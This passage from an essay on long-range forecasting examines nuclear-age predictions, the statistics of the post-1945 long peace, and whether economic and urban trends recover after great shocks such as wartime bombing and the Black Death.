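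The count also hides a change in the weapons themselves. Total American explosive power peaked in 1960, at about 20,500 megatons, seven years before the number of American warheads did. The world's usable warheads now have the combined energy of about 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports. Because large bombs waste energy, the equivalent in destroyed area is lower. If all the warheads were the same size, each would have about 14 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and destroy nearly six times the area, which makes about 56,000 Hiroshimas. (This is not much of a comfort, since the world does not have 56,000 cities of that size.)

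### Is the long peace more than luck?

A lasting change would matter most in deaths from wars between great powers. The Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on wars between states, counts about 8.6 million soldiers killed in battle in the First World War and about 16.6 million in the Second. About 900,000 died in Korea between 1950 and 1953, when American and Chinese armies fought each other. No two great powers have fought a war since then, although Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. Historians call the period since 1945 the *long peace*. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker made it part of a larger argument that violence of nearly every kind has declined.

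A long period without a very large war could also be luck, because such wars are rare and come at irregular intervals. The American computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. In his model, wars start at random at a constant average rate of about one every two years, and each war's death toll is drawn from the same distribution. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, about 30 per cent of those that reach a given death toll also reach ten times that toll. Clauset then simulated many histories from this model and checked how often they resembled the real one.

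Neither the violence of 1914–1939 nor the calm that followed was unusual in the simulations. A simple calculation illustrates this. Among the deadliest quarter of the wars, 19 began in the 117 years up to 1939 and 5 in the next 64 years. If 24 wars were scattered at random over the whole period, five or fewer would fall in the last 64 years about one time in ten. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

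The test could easily miss a real improvement, because so few large wars have happened. At the rate before 1940, about ten of the deadliest wars would have begun between 1940 and 2003. If the true rate had halved, we would expect about five, and the record contains five. The evidence therefore fits a halving of the risk rather well and no change tolerably. It makes it less likely that large wars have become almost impossible. The war in Ukraine, which came after Clauset's data ended, certainly belongs in the deadliest quarter.

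In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied wars over the past 2,000 years, allowing for unreliable death tolls. Wars that killed at least 10 million people came more than a century apart on average, and the intervals varied by even more than that, so 70 years without one is no evidence of a trend. They also warned that the average death toll of past wars may understate the true average, perhaps severely, because a few huge wars account for most of the deaths and the record may not include the largest possible one.

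Their long record is uneven, because historians have good figures for the twentieth century but poor ones for the third, and many smaller ancient wars left no trace. Pooling the data also assumes that roughly the same process produced Roman campaigns and modern wars, which is close to what is in dispute. In reply to earlier criticism by Taleb, Pinker said he had described a decline and had never promised it would last.

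Other statisticians have found signs of a change. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used much the same data as Clauset but modelled smaller wars as well as the largest. They found that 1950 best divides the series into two parts with different death tolls, with wars tending to kill fewer people after that date. Including the smaller wars adds data points, which makes a change easier to detect, but the change they found is partly in ordinary wars, and Clauset's comparison of the deadliest wars would not pick that up.

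The case for a real change is stronger for wars between great powers. There were about eight such wars between 1815 and 1945, or one every 16 years. If they had kept starting at random at that rate, the chance of none starting in the 73 years after the Korean War would be about 1 per cent. That figure exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because great-power wars came in clusters, with four of the eight between 1853 and 1871, and because people chose to study this category after noticing the gap. But the longest earlier gap after 1815 was the 38 years before the Crimean War. It seems more likely than not that the rate has fallen.

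It is much harder to establish whether nuclear weapons caused the fall, because so much else changed at about the same time. The United States stationed troops in western Europe and Japan, governments stopped recognising most conquests, and the old European empires broke up. The bomb also did not end great-power war at once, since the Korean War began after the first Soviet test and nearly five years after Hiroshima.

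Even a real fall in the frequency of great-power wars need not mean fewer deaths in the long run. If nuclear weapons made these wars ten times rarer but twenty times deadlier, the average number of war deaths per century would double, yet most people would live their whole lives in a period that looked like lasting peace.

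## How well did people forecast the nuclear age?

Forecasters judged fairly well whether a bomb was possible and how it would change strategy. They were worse at dates and costs, and worst at politics. Several forecasts made before 1945 described the world after it much better than guesses would have, which we would not expect if 1945 had been a prediction wall. Some of the poorest forecasts were made after 1945 by people who knew exactly how the bomb worked.

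### From a novel to a memorandum

Wells (1914) described a war fought with "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free*, 31 years before Hiroshima. In the novel, a scientist first releases atomic energy in 1933, atomic engines begin to power industry in 1953, and the war breaks out in 1956. The first two dates are within about a year of comparable real events. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie first made ordinary elements radioactive in 1934, and a small Soviet nuclear power station began supplying electricity in 1954.

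Wells got much of the rest wrong. His bombs keep erupting for weeks or even years. His atomic engines drive cars and aeroplanes, ruin the coal and oil industries within a few years and produce gold as a waste product. In a 1921 preface, Wells admitted that he had got far more wrong than right. He had put the war off until 1956 partly for the sake of the plot, to give his fictional chemist time to finish the discovery.

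In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, warned the British Association that anyone hoping to get power from changing one element into another was expecting "the merest moonshine", according to *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). Physicists were then firing charged particles at nuclei. Nearly all the particles missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released. Rutherford was right about that method but wrong to rule out any other, the same mistake Kelvin had made about the age of the Sun.

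The other method used neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and found it irritating. He soon realized that if a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike two more nuclei and release four, and so on. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

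Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, and few others were thinking about it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) names only one other person who had the idea of a neutron chain reaction before 1939, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. In January 1939, physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium. Enrico Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. This fits Popper's argument about undiscovered knowledge, because competent people quickly saw where fission might lead once it was public.

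In 1939 physicists still didn't know how much uranium a bomb would need. That May the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back, both far too heavy for an aeroplane to carry. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working in Britain, instead considered nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and put the minimum at about one pound.

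The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, roughly 100 times their estimate. But they had identified the critical mass as their one uncertain number and warned that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build.

They also reasoned about strategy, although they didn't feel competent to. No shelter would protect people on a large scale. Wind would carry radioactive material for miles and kill civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. The best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one, so Britain should start work even if it never meant to attack anybody. This is a clear account of deterrence, written more than five years before anyone had a bomb. (Britain nevertheless consented to the American use of the bomb in 1945.)

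Frisch and Peierls were much too optimistic about production. They thought a plant to separate the uranium might be small enough to escape notice and could finish the work in several months if all went well. Separation actually took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The British committee that followed up their memorandum was also too optimistic about production. Its 1941 estimate of the bomb's energy was about a quarter of the true figure, which Ord considers close enough for planning, but it underestimated the cost of a plant by a factor of more than 40 and the running cost per bomb by a factor of about 70.

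### Strategy at the moment of arrival

In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the American government about the consequences of the atomic bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic facts. It also argued that the United States could not rely on controlling the supply of uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had some of its own. It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated.

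They were less successful with the details. They wrote that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist in ten years, and the United States tested one five weeks later. Ten years on, the most powerful bomb tested was equal to 15 million tons. They also thought that without an international agreement, the only apparent protection against a surprise attack was to scatter the big cities' population and industry across the country. No country did this on anything like the scale they imagined.

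Governments relied on the threat of retaliation instead, and the American strategist Bernard Brodie almost immediately explained why. Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, turned away from sea power within days of Hiroshima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. By February 1946 he was circulating a draft of the book *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946).

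Brodie started from the fact that no defence stops everything. On 28 August 1944, British defences shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs that approached, and the other four reached London. That was an excellent result against ordinary explosives, but four atomic bombs would have destroyed much of the city. Brodie argued that if a country couldn't keep the bombs out, it had to be able to strike back after being hit. The military's chief purpose had been to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

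He also expected political crises to continue. In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk (2012), he suggested that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the disputes that usually lead to war. The later crises over Berlin and Cuba fit this description well. He went too far in adding that armed forces could have almost no useful purpose beyond deterrence, since American troops were fighting a large conventional war in Korea four years later.

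Brodie's principle also proved hard to apply. In the late 1950s Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Western journalists vastly underestimated how complicated retaliation would be. To retaliate, bombers had to survive the first attack, receive their orders and get through Soviet defences. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960, solved much of this problem.

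### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Because so many people had guessed the date, it is the best single test of how well forecasters predicted timing. Most of the estimates below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Langmuir's estimate is from Time's *World War III Preview*.

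| Forecaster | Made in | Expected first Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration | Less than a month, at the later end |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 | 2 years late |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 | Nearly 2 years early |
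| Irving Langmuir, chemist who had visited the Soviet Union | 1946 | About 1949 | Correct |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 | At least 2 years late |
| CIA | August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | 4 years late |

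The CIA issued its final estimate five days before the first Soviet atomic test. The agency's estimates had become more precise but less accurate as the test approached, and several people had made closer forecasts three or four years earlier. If forecasts simply became vaguer with distance, the agency's estimates should have improved over time. President Truman reportedly thought the Soviets would never build an atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

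People with more secret information also tended to do worse. Groves knew that the Americans and their allies had quietly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineering. Gordin thinks the resulting uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project, but Groves underestimated what Stalin could extract from a ruined economy by force. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying inside his own project, which historians often credit with saving the Soviets one or two years.

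The CIA had better evidence about the Soviet atomic programme than it used. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and the quantity suggested production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. This was far more than the analysts believed the Soviets could mine. They trusted pre-war geological surveys instead, and concluded that the programme must be going badly.

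The analysts' method would have worked better with the right starting date. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had, at best, just reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942, when the first small reactor started up. The Americans tested a bomb two years, seven months and two weeks after that. Adding this interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the earliest possible date. But the first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946. Adding the same interval to that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test.

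Gordin also points out that people rarely explained what they were forecasting. A country might "have the bomb" when it understands the design, starts a reactor, explodes a test device or builds up a stockpile. Franck and colleagues wrote only that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, so their forecast looks accurate only if that means a first test. Many other people kept repeating "five years", and someone who gave that answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949 appeared consistent but had made three different forecasts.

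### World government or ruin

Many intelligent people thought that nuclear weapons left only two possibilities, world government or catastrophe. Wells had made this the main thesis of his novel, arguing that science had made separate sovereign states impossible and that clinging to them might destroy the human race. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in "The Future of Mankind" (1950) that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

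None of these had happened by 2000. Russell had allowed for an unforeseeable event, but the actual outcome was a long armed stalemate between hostile states, much like the one Brodie had described in 1946. According to Time, the American chemist Harold Urey expected Americans to lose their liberties under a military dictatorship well before any bombs fell. The arms race did bring secrecy and loyalty investigations, but it did not bring a military dictatorship.

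In a speech to American scientists in December 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that, if the arms race continued, China and several other states would have nuclear weapons within six years at most, and some of the bombs would go off within ten. China did test a bomb in 1964, but nobody had used one in war by 1970. Snow's forecast was conditional on the absence of restrictions, and governments did ban above-ground nuclear tests in 1963. But the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing, so the ban does little to excuse his error.

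In March 1963, when there were four nuclear states, President Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also mentioned 25 as a possibility for the 1970s. By the end of 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which had tested a single device. There were still only nine in 2023 (Scoblic 2023, *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*), not counting South Africa, which had built six bombs and later dismantled them.

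Kennedy was roughly right about which countries could build a bomb. Sweden, Canada, West Germany and Japan all had the engineers and the money. He overestimated how many would want one after considering the cost, and an American promise of protection persuaded some that they didn't need one. He had also qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful", and in 1968 governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. His warning may have helped to prevent what it predicted, though nobody knows how many more countries would have built weapons without the treaty.

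Most of the forecasts in an undated list of dangers published by the Hudson Institute, apparently from the 1960s, also remain untested, because nuclear weapons never spread as widely as the list assumes. It suggests that once they had, even a quarrel over fishing rights might lead a country to fire one as a demonstration, and that the world might have 30 or 40 years before the system broke down. Britain quarrelled with Iceland over cod three times between 1958 and 1976 and gave way each time without anyone mentioning its nuclear weapons, but Iceland had none, so those disputes did not test the forecast.

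American intelligence agencies had a mixed record of forecasting individual countries' nuclear programmes. In late August 1964 they saw that China's test site would soon be ready, but judged that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year because it lacked the material for one. China tested one in October. The agencies had nearly repeated their mistake of 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb earlier than they expected, but the government corrected the forecast in September by announcing that a Chinese test might be close. In 1965 analysts expected India to explode a nuclear device within a few years. It took nine, and the test surprised them. They underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2002 they overestimated what was left of it.

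### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that it was not too much to expect that "our children" would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. Von Neumann made a similar forecast a year later. Historians still argue over whether Strauss meant ordinary reactors or fusion, which no power station yet used. The forecast was wrong either way, because household electricity is still metered two generations later.

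Others had predicted the opposite. In the early 1950s Guy Suits, the director of research at General Electric, said that atomic power would be expensive. He was thinking of the cost of the plant rather than the fuel. In the same sentence as his energy forecast, Strauss correctly predicted fast and safe air travel, as well as the end of great regional famines, which became much rarer but did not disappear.

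### Which kinds of forecast held up?

| Type | Better forecasts | Worse forecasts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Szilard on a chain reaction; Frisch and Peierls on a bomb small enough to carry | Rutherford on atomic power; Wells on atomic cars | Good, especially after the discovery of fission |
| Cost | Suits on expensive atomic power | The British committee of 1941; Strauss on cheap electricity | Poor, and usually too low |
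| Strategic logic | Frisch and Peierls on counter-threats; Franck and colleagues on an arms race; Brodie on retaliation | Franck and colleagues on scattering the cities; Brodie on armed forces having almost no other use | Good on general principles |
| Timing | Langmuir on the Soviet bomb | Groves and the CIA on the Soviet bomb; Franck and colleagues on larger bombs | Mixed, and often wrong by years |
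| Political outcome | Brodie on continuing crises | Russell on world government or ruin; Snow on war; Kennedy on the number of nuclear states | Poor |

The better forecasts mostly follow from a few stable facts. A chain reaction obeys the same physics everywhere, and a country that can't stop every bomb has to consider retaliation whoever governs it. Costs and political outcomes were harder to forecast, because costs depend on thousands of engineering problems that people discover only during construction, and political outcomes depend on what many governments decide over several decades. We would expect this pattern if different kinds of forecast fail for different reasons, but not if there had been a prediction wall in 1945, which would have made all of them fail.

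### Did we pick the hits afterwards?

Thousands of people wrote about atomic energy before 1950, and we remember those who turned out to be right. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2014) concedes that Brodie got some predictions wrong but judges that nobody foresaw the nuclear future better. That may be true, but the writer was judging 68 years later and knew what had happened.

The table's estimates of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb ranged from 1947 to 1965 and beyond, with several between 1949 and 1953. Somebody was nearly bound to name the right year, so Langmuir's correct guess is weak evidence that he knew something the others didn't. He did have a reason for his guess, though, since he had met Soviet scientists and thought highly of them.

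Checking all of a document's forecasts gives a fairer picture than quoting its best one. Franck and colleagues made about nine claims that we can check. They were right that secrecy would soon fail, that the Soviets would find uranium, that an arms race would start at once and that a rival would need about four years to build a bomb. They were wrong about the time needed for a 20,000-ton bomb and about the need to scatter the cities. They expected other nations to draw level in eight to ten years, but the Soviet arsenal did not match the American one in numbers until the late 1970s. They doubted that Americans would approve of using the bomb without warning, but in an August 1945 Gallup poll 85 per cent approved of its use. They also doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender, and historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed.

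Four of the report's claims were right, four were wrong and one is in dispute. That record is much more ordinary than the report's reputation, but still far better than guessing, because the claims were specific and could have been wrong in many ways. Wells does worse on the same test, as he recognised himself.

People also remember spectacular failures. They still quote Rutherford's "moonshine" and Strauss's "too cheap to meter" because they are funny, but forget the engineers who gave sensible estimates. The sample therefore has too many brilliant forecasts and too many foolish ones, so it is a poor guide to how often forecasters were right. It is more useful for comparing types of forecast, since extreme forecasts of every type are presumably more likely to become famous. Measuring the success rate requires collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known and scoring every one, as the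 psychologist Philip Tetlock later did for the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Were the pessimists wrong, or were we lucky?

Snow and others expected a nuclear war that did not happen, but the war may still have been likely. If a doctor gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of dying in an operation and the patient survives, that doesn't mean the doctor's estimate was wrong.

There is very little evidence. Scoblic quotes the historian Francis Gavin, who summarizes it in three numbers: two bombs used, nine states with nuclear weapons and no nuclear wars. Deterrence theory predicts the absence of war, but luck could also explain it, and Scoblic argues that we can't tell how much was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

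We can still work out which estimates of the risk of nuclear war are implausibly high, given the record. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is p every year, independent of other years. The chance of getting from 1949, when a second country became a nuclear power, to 2026 without a nuclear war is then (1 − p)⁷⁷.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 93 per cent |
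| 1 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

A forecast that put the risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent a year is consistent with 77 years of peace, which would then have had a probability of about 46 per cent. Snow's 1960 forecast fits the record much less well. If by "certainty" he meant a 99 per cent chance within a decade, he gave the actual outcome a 1 per cent chance. A rival who put the risk at 10 per cent over the same decade gave it a 90 per cent chance. Anyone who had trusted the two equally in 1960 should therefore have favoured the rival by 90 to 1 in 1970. Snow's estimate could have been right only if the world was very lucky.

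The record is much weaker evidence for deciding between moderate pessimists and optimists. The absence of nuclear war so far is only about twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as under 1 per cent. Yet over the next hundred years, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent implies about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 1 per cent implies about 63 per cent.

The actual risk varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, most of the Cold War's total risk may have fallen within a few days. During the crisis, according to several accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American depth charges wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Such near misses are evidence about the risk, but people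 interpret them in opposite ways. They may show that one bad decision could have started a war, or that at each stage somebody had both the authority and a strong reason to say no.

A war large enough to kill nearly everyone might leave nobody to record it, so people looking back will always find that no such war has happened. Some philosophers therefore argue that our survival is weaker evidence about the risk than the table implies. This matters little for Snow's forecast, because he predicted only that some of the bombs would go off, and a war that destroyed a few cities would have left plenty of people to record it.

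The luck objection applies to the optimists as well. Brodie claimed that the threat of retaliation would deter attacks on great powers, and everything that has happened since 1946 fits that claim. It also fits the weaker claim that the threat deters most such attacks and luck prevented the rest.

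## Do trends return to their old path after a great shock?

An unforeseen shock does little harm to long-range forecasts if its effects fade. Someone in 1940 who ranked Japan's cities by their likely size in 1965 would have got much of the order right without knowing about the coming air raids. Statisticians usually start from two simple models of how a series responds to a shock.

### Fading shocks and permanent ones

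Let y be the logarithm of some quantity, such as income per person, so that steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. In a *trend-reverting* series,

y(t) = a + b·t + u(t), where u(t) = φ·u(t−1) + e(t).

The line a + b·t is the trend, b is its growth rate, u is the deviation from the trend and e is this year's shock. The factor φ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's deviation that remains this year. If φ is 0.9, a deviation of 10 per cent shrinks to 9 per cent after one year and 8.1 per cent after two. Half of it is gone after about 6.6 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9).

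A *random walk with drift* adds steady growth to an ordinary random walk:

y(t) = y(t−1) + b + e(t).

This series has no trend line to return to, so a 10 per cent loss this year leaves every later value 10 per cent lower than it would have been, even though the growth rate returns to b immediately.

The two models imply very different long-range forecasts. The table assumes φ = 0.9 and yearly shocks with a typical size of 2 per cent. The standard error is the typical size of a forecast's mistake.

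| Years ahead | Left of a 10 per cent loss, trend-reverting | Left of it, random walk | Standard error, trend-reverting | Standard error, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 per cent | 10 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 5 | 5.9 per cent | 10 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| 25 | 0.7 per cent | 10 per cent | 4.6 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 100 | Almost nothing | 10 per cent | 4.6 per cent | 20 per cent |

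In the first model, the standard error never exceeds 2 ÷ √(1 − 0.9²), or about 4.6 per cent, because old shocks fade as fast as new ones arrive. In the second, it is 2 × √(years ahead) per cent, which grows without limit.

Both columns understate the likely forecast error because they treat the growth rate, b, as known exactly. An error of half a percentage point in b puts a 25-year forecast off by about 13 per cent, more than either model's standard error.

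### Why short records rarely decide

In 1982 the economists Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested whether 14 long US data series, including output, wages and prices, followed a random walk. They could not reject a random walk for any series except unemployment. Many economists concluded that shocks to output are largely permanent. But failing to reject a random walk is weak evidence for one, because the test seldom rejects it even when it is false.

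The problem arises because the trend is fitted afterwards. The best straight line through 50 years of a random walk will always cross the series, so the series seems to be pulled back towards the line. Because the test has to allow for this illusion, the standard version rejects a random walk only if the estimate of φ is below about 0.6 with 50 yearly figures, or below about 0.8 with 100. If the true φ is 0.9, the test will therefore usually fail to reject a random walk. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined Nelson and Plosser's series and found that the tests can't distinguish between the rival models, even though the models imply very different lasting effects.

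*Unit Roots in Real GNP* (Christiano and Eichenbaum, 1989) argues that the question is close to unanswerable and may not matter. The only testable difference between a series that returns to its trend and one that doesn't is how much a shock today should change the forecast for the infinitely distant future, and no finite record reaches that far. Researchers get an answer by assuming that short-run movements reveal long-run ones, and the answer depends on the details of that assumption. When Christiano and Eichenbaum modelled post-war American growth using two quarters of past growth and two of past shocks, shocks to output looked permanent, but when they used three of each, the shocks looked temporary. They didn't think the data could settle the matter even for a five-year horizon.

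The econometrician Pierre Perron gave a third answer in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989). He argued that ordinary shocks fade and only a few great ones last. He treated the crash of 1929 as a one-time drop in the level of the trend, imposed from outside, and retested the same 14 series. He could reject the random walk for 11 of them. He could also reject it for quarterly output after the war, once he allowed a single change of slope in 1973, the year of the oil shock.

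Perron picked his dates knowing what had happened, which makes reversion easier to find. His result is also of limited use to a forecaster, because nobody in 1928 could have known to exclude the 1929 crash. Wartime bombing provides a better test, because it was a large shock of known size and date that hit some places and spared others.

### Bombed cities

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) followed 303 Japanese cities through the Second World War. American bombers attacked 66 of them and destroyed about half of the built-up area in the median target. Around 80 per cent of the cities escaped almost untouched, including Kyoto, the fifth largest. The damage also varied for reasons unrelated to a city's prospects, such as the weather, the range of the aircraft and how much practice the crews had.

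The test compares the growth of each city's share of the population from 1947 to 1960 with its growth from 1940 to 1947. If shocks are permanent, wartime losses don't predict later growth, and the coefficient linking the two is 0. If shocks fade completely, each percentage point lost in the war is followed by a percentage point of extra growth, and the coefficient is −1. In general, the coefficient equals φ − 1, with φ now measured over the whole period instead of one year.

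Wartime growth reflects things besides bombing, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per person. The coefficient was −1.048, with a standard error of 0.097. But cities that were growing fast before the war might have kept doing so. When Davis and Weinstein controlled for growth between 1925 and 1940, the coefficient was −0.759, so a city that had lost 20 per cent relative to the others had regained about 15 of those points by 1960. This is roughly what a yearly φ of 0.9 would produce over 13 years. When they extended the period to 1965, the coefficient was −1.027, so the typical city had recovered its entire relative loss within 20 years of the war.

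Most of the people missing from the cities in 1947 were alive and living elsewhere. In cities with casualties, an average of about 1 per cent of the inhabitants had died, so much of the recovery could be refugees going home. That explanation doesn't work for Hiroshima or Nagasaki, where the bombs immediately killed about 21 and 8.5 per cent of the population, by estimates that Davis and Weinstein considered too low. Hiroshima had 171,000 people in 1946, about half its wartime number, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *World War II to the Early Postwar Period*. Many Japanese feared radiation and shunned survivors, and people could have moved to nearby cities of similar size. Both cities nevertheless returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly than most.

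Government money explains little of this recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by between 55 and 96 per cent from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth in each city. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein extended the test from population to manufacturing and found that bombed cities typically regained the same industries they had before the bombing.

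*The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2006) compared 584 districts and found no robust effect of American bombing on poverty, literacy or population density by 2002. Miguel and Roland later published a correction, *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*, because they had misplaced districts when converting map coordinates, so the original estimates should be treated with some caution.

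Studies like these compare one place with another, which limits what they can show about whole countries. Japan's cities returned to their old places in the ranking, but the country's income per person grew so fast in the 1950s and 1960s that by 1973 it was far above its pre-war trend. Davis and Weinstein also admitted that the large temporary effect could hide a small permanent one, which would show only over a much longer period.

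### Two per cent a year

The United States is the best-known case of a whole economy that kept to its path. According to the economist Charles Jones in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, income per person, adjusted for inflation, rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold increase, or about 2 per cent a year. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Jones plots the logarithm of income against time and gets very nearly a straight line.

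The Great Depression is the one conspicuous departure from the trend. Output per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, then returned to about its earlier trend during the Second World War, in both level and growth rate. A forecaster in 1929 who extended the trend to the end of the century would have got average income about right, despite not foreseeing the Depression, the war, the atomic bomb or the computer.

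With yearly shocks of 4 per cent, a random walk would typically drift about 50 per cent from its expected course in 150 years. The American series has stayed much closer to its trend line than that, which suggests reversion but doesn't prove it, because Jones drew the line after seeing all the data. Someone who estimated growth at 1.8 per cent a year in 1900, a reasonable figure, would have predicted a level nearly a fifth too low a century later.

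Jones lists steam engines, electricity, internal combustion, tractors and semiconductors, each of which changed how people worked without speeding up growth. He suggests that a great invention every few decades may be what kept growth at 2 per cent, and that growth would have slowed without such inventions. If so, a chart of income per person is the wrong place to look for historical singularities, because the line could stay straight through any number of them as long as they came at a steady pace.

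The steadiness also had temporary supports. Jones divides the 2 per cent since the 1950s as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More research relative to the size of the economy | 0.7 |
| More education per person | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents and of other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth, and so more people to find ideas | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

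Only population growth can continue indefinitely, and birth rates are falling. The share of people doing research can't rise for ever, and Americans' years of schooling have nearly stopped increasing. Keeping a trend going may also take more and more effort. By the 2010s, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip needed 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. As Popper warned about trends in general, a forecaster who extends the line is assuming that these conditions will last or that others will replace them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones still puts the rate at roughly 2 per cent but thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise it.

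### After the Black Death

The plague of 1347 to 1352 killed people but left buildings, tools and fields intact, so it is nearly the opposite of bombing as a natural experiment. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, estimate that it killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population, a figure they call conservative.

Malthus's argument implies that wages should rise after a plague and then return to their old level. If ten families farm 100 acres and four die, each surviving family has 16.7 acres instead of 10, so labour is scarce and well paid until the population grows back. A rival theory, which economists trace to Adam Smith, predicts that income should fall, because a smaller population supports fewer markets and less specialised work.

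Both theories get some support. For the first two years there was mostly chaos. Crops rotted in the fields, and real wages in England dropped by about 20 per cent. In Florence, on the other hand, an unskilled builder's real wage rose by 87 per cent between 1348 and 1350. Over the following century the paths were these:

- **England.** Real wages rose until about 1450, then fell as the population recovered. Income per person rose less, partly because people worked fewer days. In the seventeenth century both began a lasting rise.
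- **Northern Italy.** Wages and income per person both rose, began to fall in the sixteenth century, and went on falling until the nineteenth.
- **Spain.** Income per person fell. The country had been short of people before the plague, so losing more of them broke up trade without freeing much useful land.

Wages therefore reverted roughly as Malthus would have expected, but only after a century or more. The delay was partly due to further outbreaks of plague, which recurred in Europe until the early eighteenth century. England had about 5 million people in 1300 but only about 3 million in 1500. The wage records are thin and come largely from building sites and big farms.

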